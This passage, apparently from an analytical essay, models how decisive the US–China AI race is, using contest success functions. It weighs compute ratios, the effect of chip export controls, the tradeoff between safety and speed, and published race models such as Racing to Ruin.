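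The last column also shows why risk doesn't always rise with decisiveness. At r = 2.7, the reckless state that is behind still wins about one race in five. When luck plays no part, it never wins, so the risk falls from 33% to 22%.

These percentages are only as reliable as the value of G. If abandoning safety were worth a hundredfold increase in compute, two equal states would face a 52% risk at r = 1 instead of 4%. The model also assumes that every unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount, which is unrealistic if safety takes a share of a state's compute. Raising that share from 0 to 10% reduces performance very little, while raising it from 80% to 90% halves the compute left for everything else.

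### A 5 to 1 lead in compute

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. The 2026 figures from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart imply a ratio of about 7 to 1. Those figures cover the compute each country has gained since 2022, so the higher ratio doesn't show that the American lead grew.

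The following table shows how often the United States would win if each country were a single contestant, and the gain in percentage points from another 10% of compute. The exponents below 2.7 come from single votes and games, which are a doubtful basis for modeling a race.

| r | Wins at 5 to 1 | Wins at 7 to 1 | Gain from 10% more compute at parity | Gain from 10% more compute at 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
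| 0.25 | 60% | 62% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 71% | 74% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 83% | 88% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.25 | 88% | 92% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 2.7 | 98.7% | 99.5% | 6.4 | 0.3 |

The gains follow from the slope of the ratio form. If P is the chance of winning, then

change in P ≈ r × P × (1 − P) × (proportional change in compute)

At parity, P × (1 − P) is one quarter, so the gain is proportional to r. For a country already 5 to 1 ahead, the gain peaks when r is just under 1. At higher values of r it falls, because the leader is already so likely to win. In a very decisive race, a large lead is therefore valuable, but extending it adds almost nothing to the leader's chance of winning.

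The compute ratio between countries may be the wrong one to use, because countries divide their chips among many companies. AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, though it doesn't use all of it for AI, and that OpenAI has 5% to 10%. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has barely 1%. In AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers 10% of world compute into one national project, while the largest American project has 15% to 20%. The American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, and at r = 1 it would win 60% to 67% of the time.

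The United States would also have several attempts. If five American projects each had 15% of world compute and the Chinese project had 10%, the chance that some American project won would be 85% at r = 0.25 and 94% at r = 2.7. Having five attempts matters more here than the exponent. That holds only if the American projects' luck is independent, but they may well make the same mistakes.

### What chip export controls buy

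The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022. AI Futures Project argues that if near-term AI progress determines the future, small differences in how the restrictions are enforced could decide whether America or China dominates it. Taken literally, this requires a very large exponent r, which would have to be about 23 for 10% more compute to raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 90%.

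The argument is more plausible for differences that build up over years. The group expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement is weak, but expects a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or later if enforcement is strict.

The group tentatively estimates that the existing controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If those companies would otherwise have spent the same money on 1.6 times as many chips, the American lead would have been roughly 3.1 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

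| r | US chance at 3.1 to 1 | US chance at 5 to 1 | Gain from the controls | US chance at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 60% | 3 points | 64% |
| 0.55 | 65% | 71% | 6 points | 78% |
| 1 | 76% | 83% | 8 points | 91% |
| 1.25 | 81% | 88% | 8 points | 95% |
| 2.7 | 96% | 99% | 3 points | 99.8% |

The controls add 3 to 8 percentage points at every exponent in the table. That could still be worth a great deal if the prize is as large as the group believes. A 1.6-fold difference in compute is worth about two months of progress if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and three and a half months if it grows 5-fold. This estimate doesn't depend on r.

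Controls could also affect safety. In the two-state model above, widening the lead from 3.1 to 5 lowers the probability of disaster from 47% to 33% if r is 2.7, but leaves it at about 8% if r is 1. The argument that a wide lead gives the leader time to be careful therefore depends on the race being fairly decisive.

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that AI competition has no finish line, and that a temporary lead brings small rewards unless a country uses it to disable its rival permanently. If they are right, a probability of winning is the wrong measure of what controls achieve, and the estimate of two to three and a half months is more useful.

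Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks so fast that a leader's progress helps its rivals catch up. OpenAI released o1 without explaining its methods, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic says that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to train their models on more than 16 million exchanges with its own. Such leaks weaken a lead in algorithms much more than a lead in chips. Arbel and Tokson themselves note that leads in advanced chip-making equipment have lasted for decades, and they accept that a lasting American lead might come from chip design and data centres. But they oppose giving up ordinary safety regulation for the sake of speed.

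They also expect rivals to catch up partly because returns to scale are logarithmic. This argument is weaker, because the ratio form already assumes logarithmic returns and is compatible with any exponent. Logarithmic returns do count against the claim that an AI able to improve itself would pull away from its rivals without limit.

Controls may also push Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently, as Arbel and Tokson point out. To cancel a 60% increase in cost, those developers would need methods 1.6 times as efficient as those they would have had without the controls. If better algorithms triple the value of compute each year, a gain of that size takes about five months. It would cancel the disadvantage only if American companies did not copy the methods.

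AI Futures Project doubts that talent can make up the difference, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model of AI-driven research, having 1,000 times as much top talent speeds up progress only 25-fold. That figure comes from the group's own modelling, so it is more an assumption about the future than evidence against the objection.

Timing matters as much as the exponent. The group expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if very capable AI doesn't arrive until the 2030s.

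### What the 2026 models assume

Recent models mostly use the difference form, and none of those in the table below estimates decisiveness from the results of actual races.

| Model | What decides the contest | Form | Source of the decisiveness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | capability minus safety | highest score wins | assumed to have no limit |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | capability minus safety | difference | varied across a range |
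| Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager | compute raised to a power | ratio | set at 0.5 for illustration |
| Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin* | time spent developing | difference, in one example | varied across a range |
| Gan | arrival date | difference | fitted to an assumed level of research |

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop for good. Going further raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. In the contest example, each firm's market share depends on the technology gap multiplied by a decisiveness parameter, γ. The firms receive these shares continuously, so the model doesn't need a finish line.

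If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where

risk of disaster per unit of time = β + γ/2

Here β is the rate at which a firm's profits would grow even if market shares stayed fixed. Decisiveness therefore adds directly to the risk that two evenly matched firms will tolerate. With the paper's illustrative values, the latest possible stopping time is 1.0 when γ is 0, 3.5 when γ is 1 and 4.7 when γ is 2. The earliest time at which the more advanced firm might stop is 1.0, 1.9 and 1.6 for the same values of γ. It falls between the last two because, when γ is high, a firm far ahead already has nearly the whole market and gains little by continuing.

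An exponent for compute doesn't fit directly into this model, because both firms advance at the same speed regardless of their compute. However, one could treat technology as the natural logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, γ would then be about 2.7 × r per year. If one unit of time in the example is a year, the latest stopping time would be 2.9 years at r = 0.25 and 5.3 years at r = 1. Fudenberg and Koh chose the other values only to illustrate the model, so the comparison between the two times is more informative than either figure.

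Gan uses a contest over arrival dates in which a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. The conversion gives an r of 0.44 for a company that halves its research compute and 0.42 for small changes from the baseline.

Other exponents change the results considerably. At r = 0.25, Gan's three companies would race about as hard as the two companies in another of his cases, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to roughly 54%. At r = 0.6, the bottom of the range for developers, the companies would put all the compute they could into research, and the probability would be 81%. It would stay there at any higher exponent, because the companies would have no more compute to move into research.

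The baseline isn't evidence for an r of 0.42, because Gan fitted its decisiveness to an assumed level of research. As he notes, that level fixes only the product of decisiveness and the prize's share of the industry's value. A small prize in a decisive race can therefore produce the same spending as a large prize in an indecisive one. Even perfect data on companies' budgets wouldn't distinguish these cases, but an independent measurement of decisiveness would.

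Emery-Xu and colleagues also say m is hard to quantify, and suggest looking at how confident participants are about the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain, and the authors infer that the race had become more decisive. But doubt about how much uranium a bomb needs applies to every country trying to build one, so it has little effect on who finishes first.
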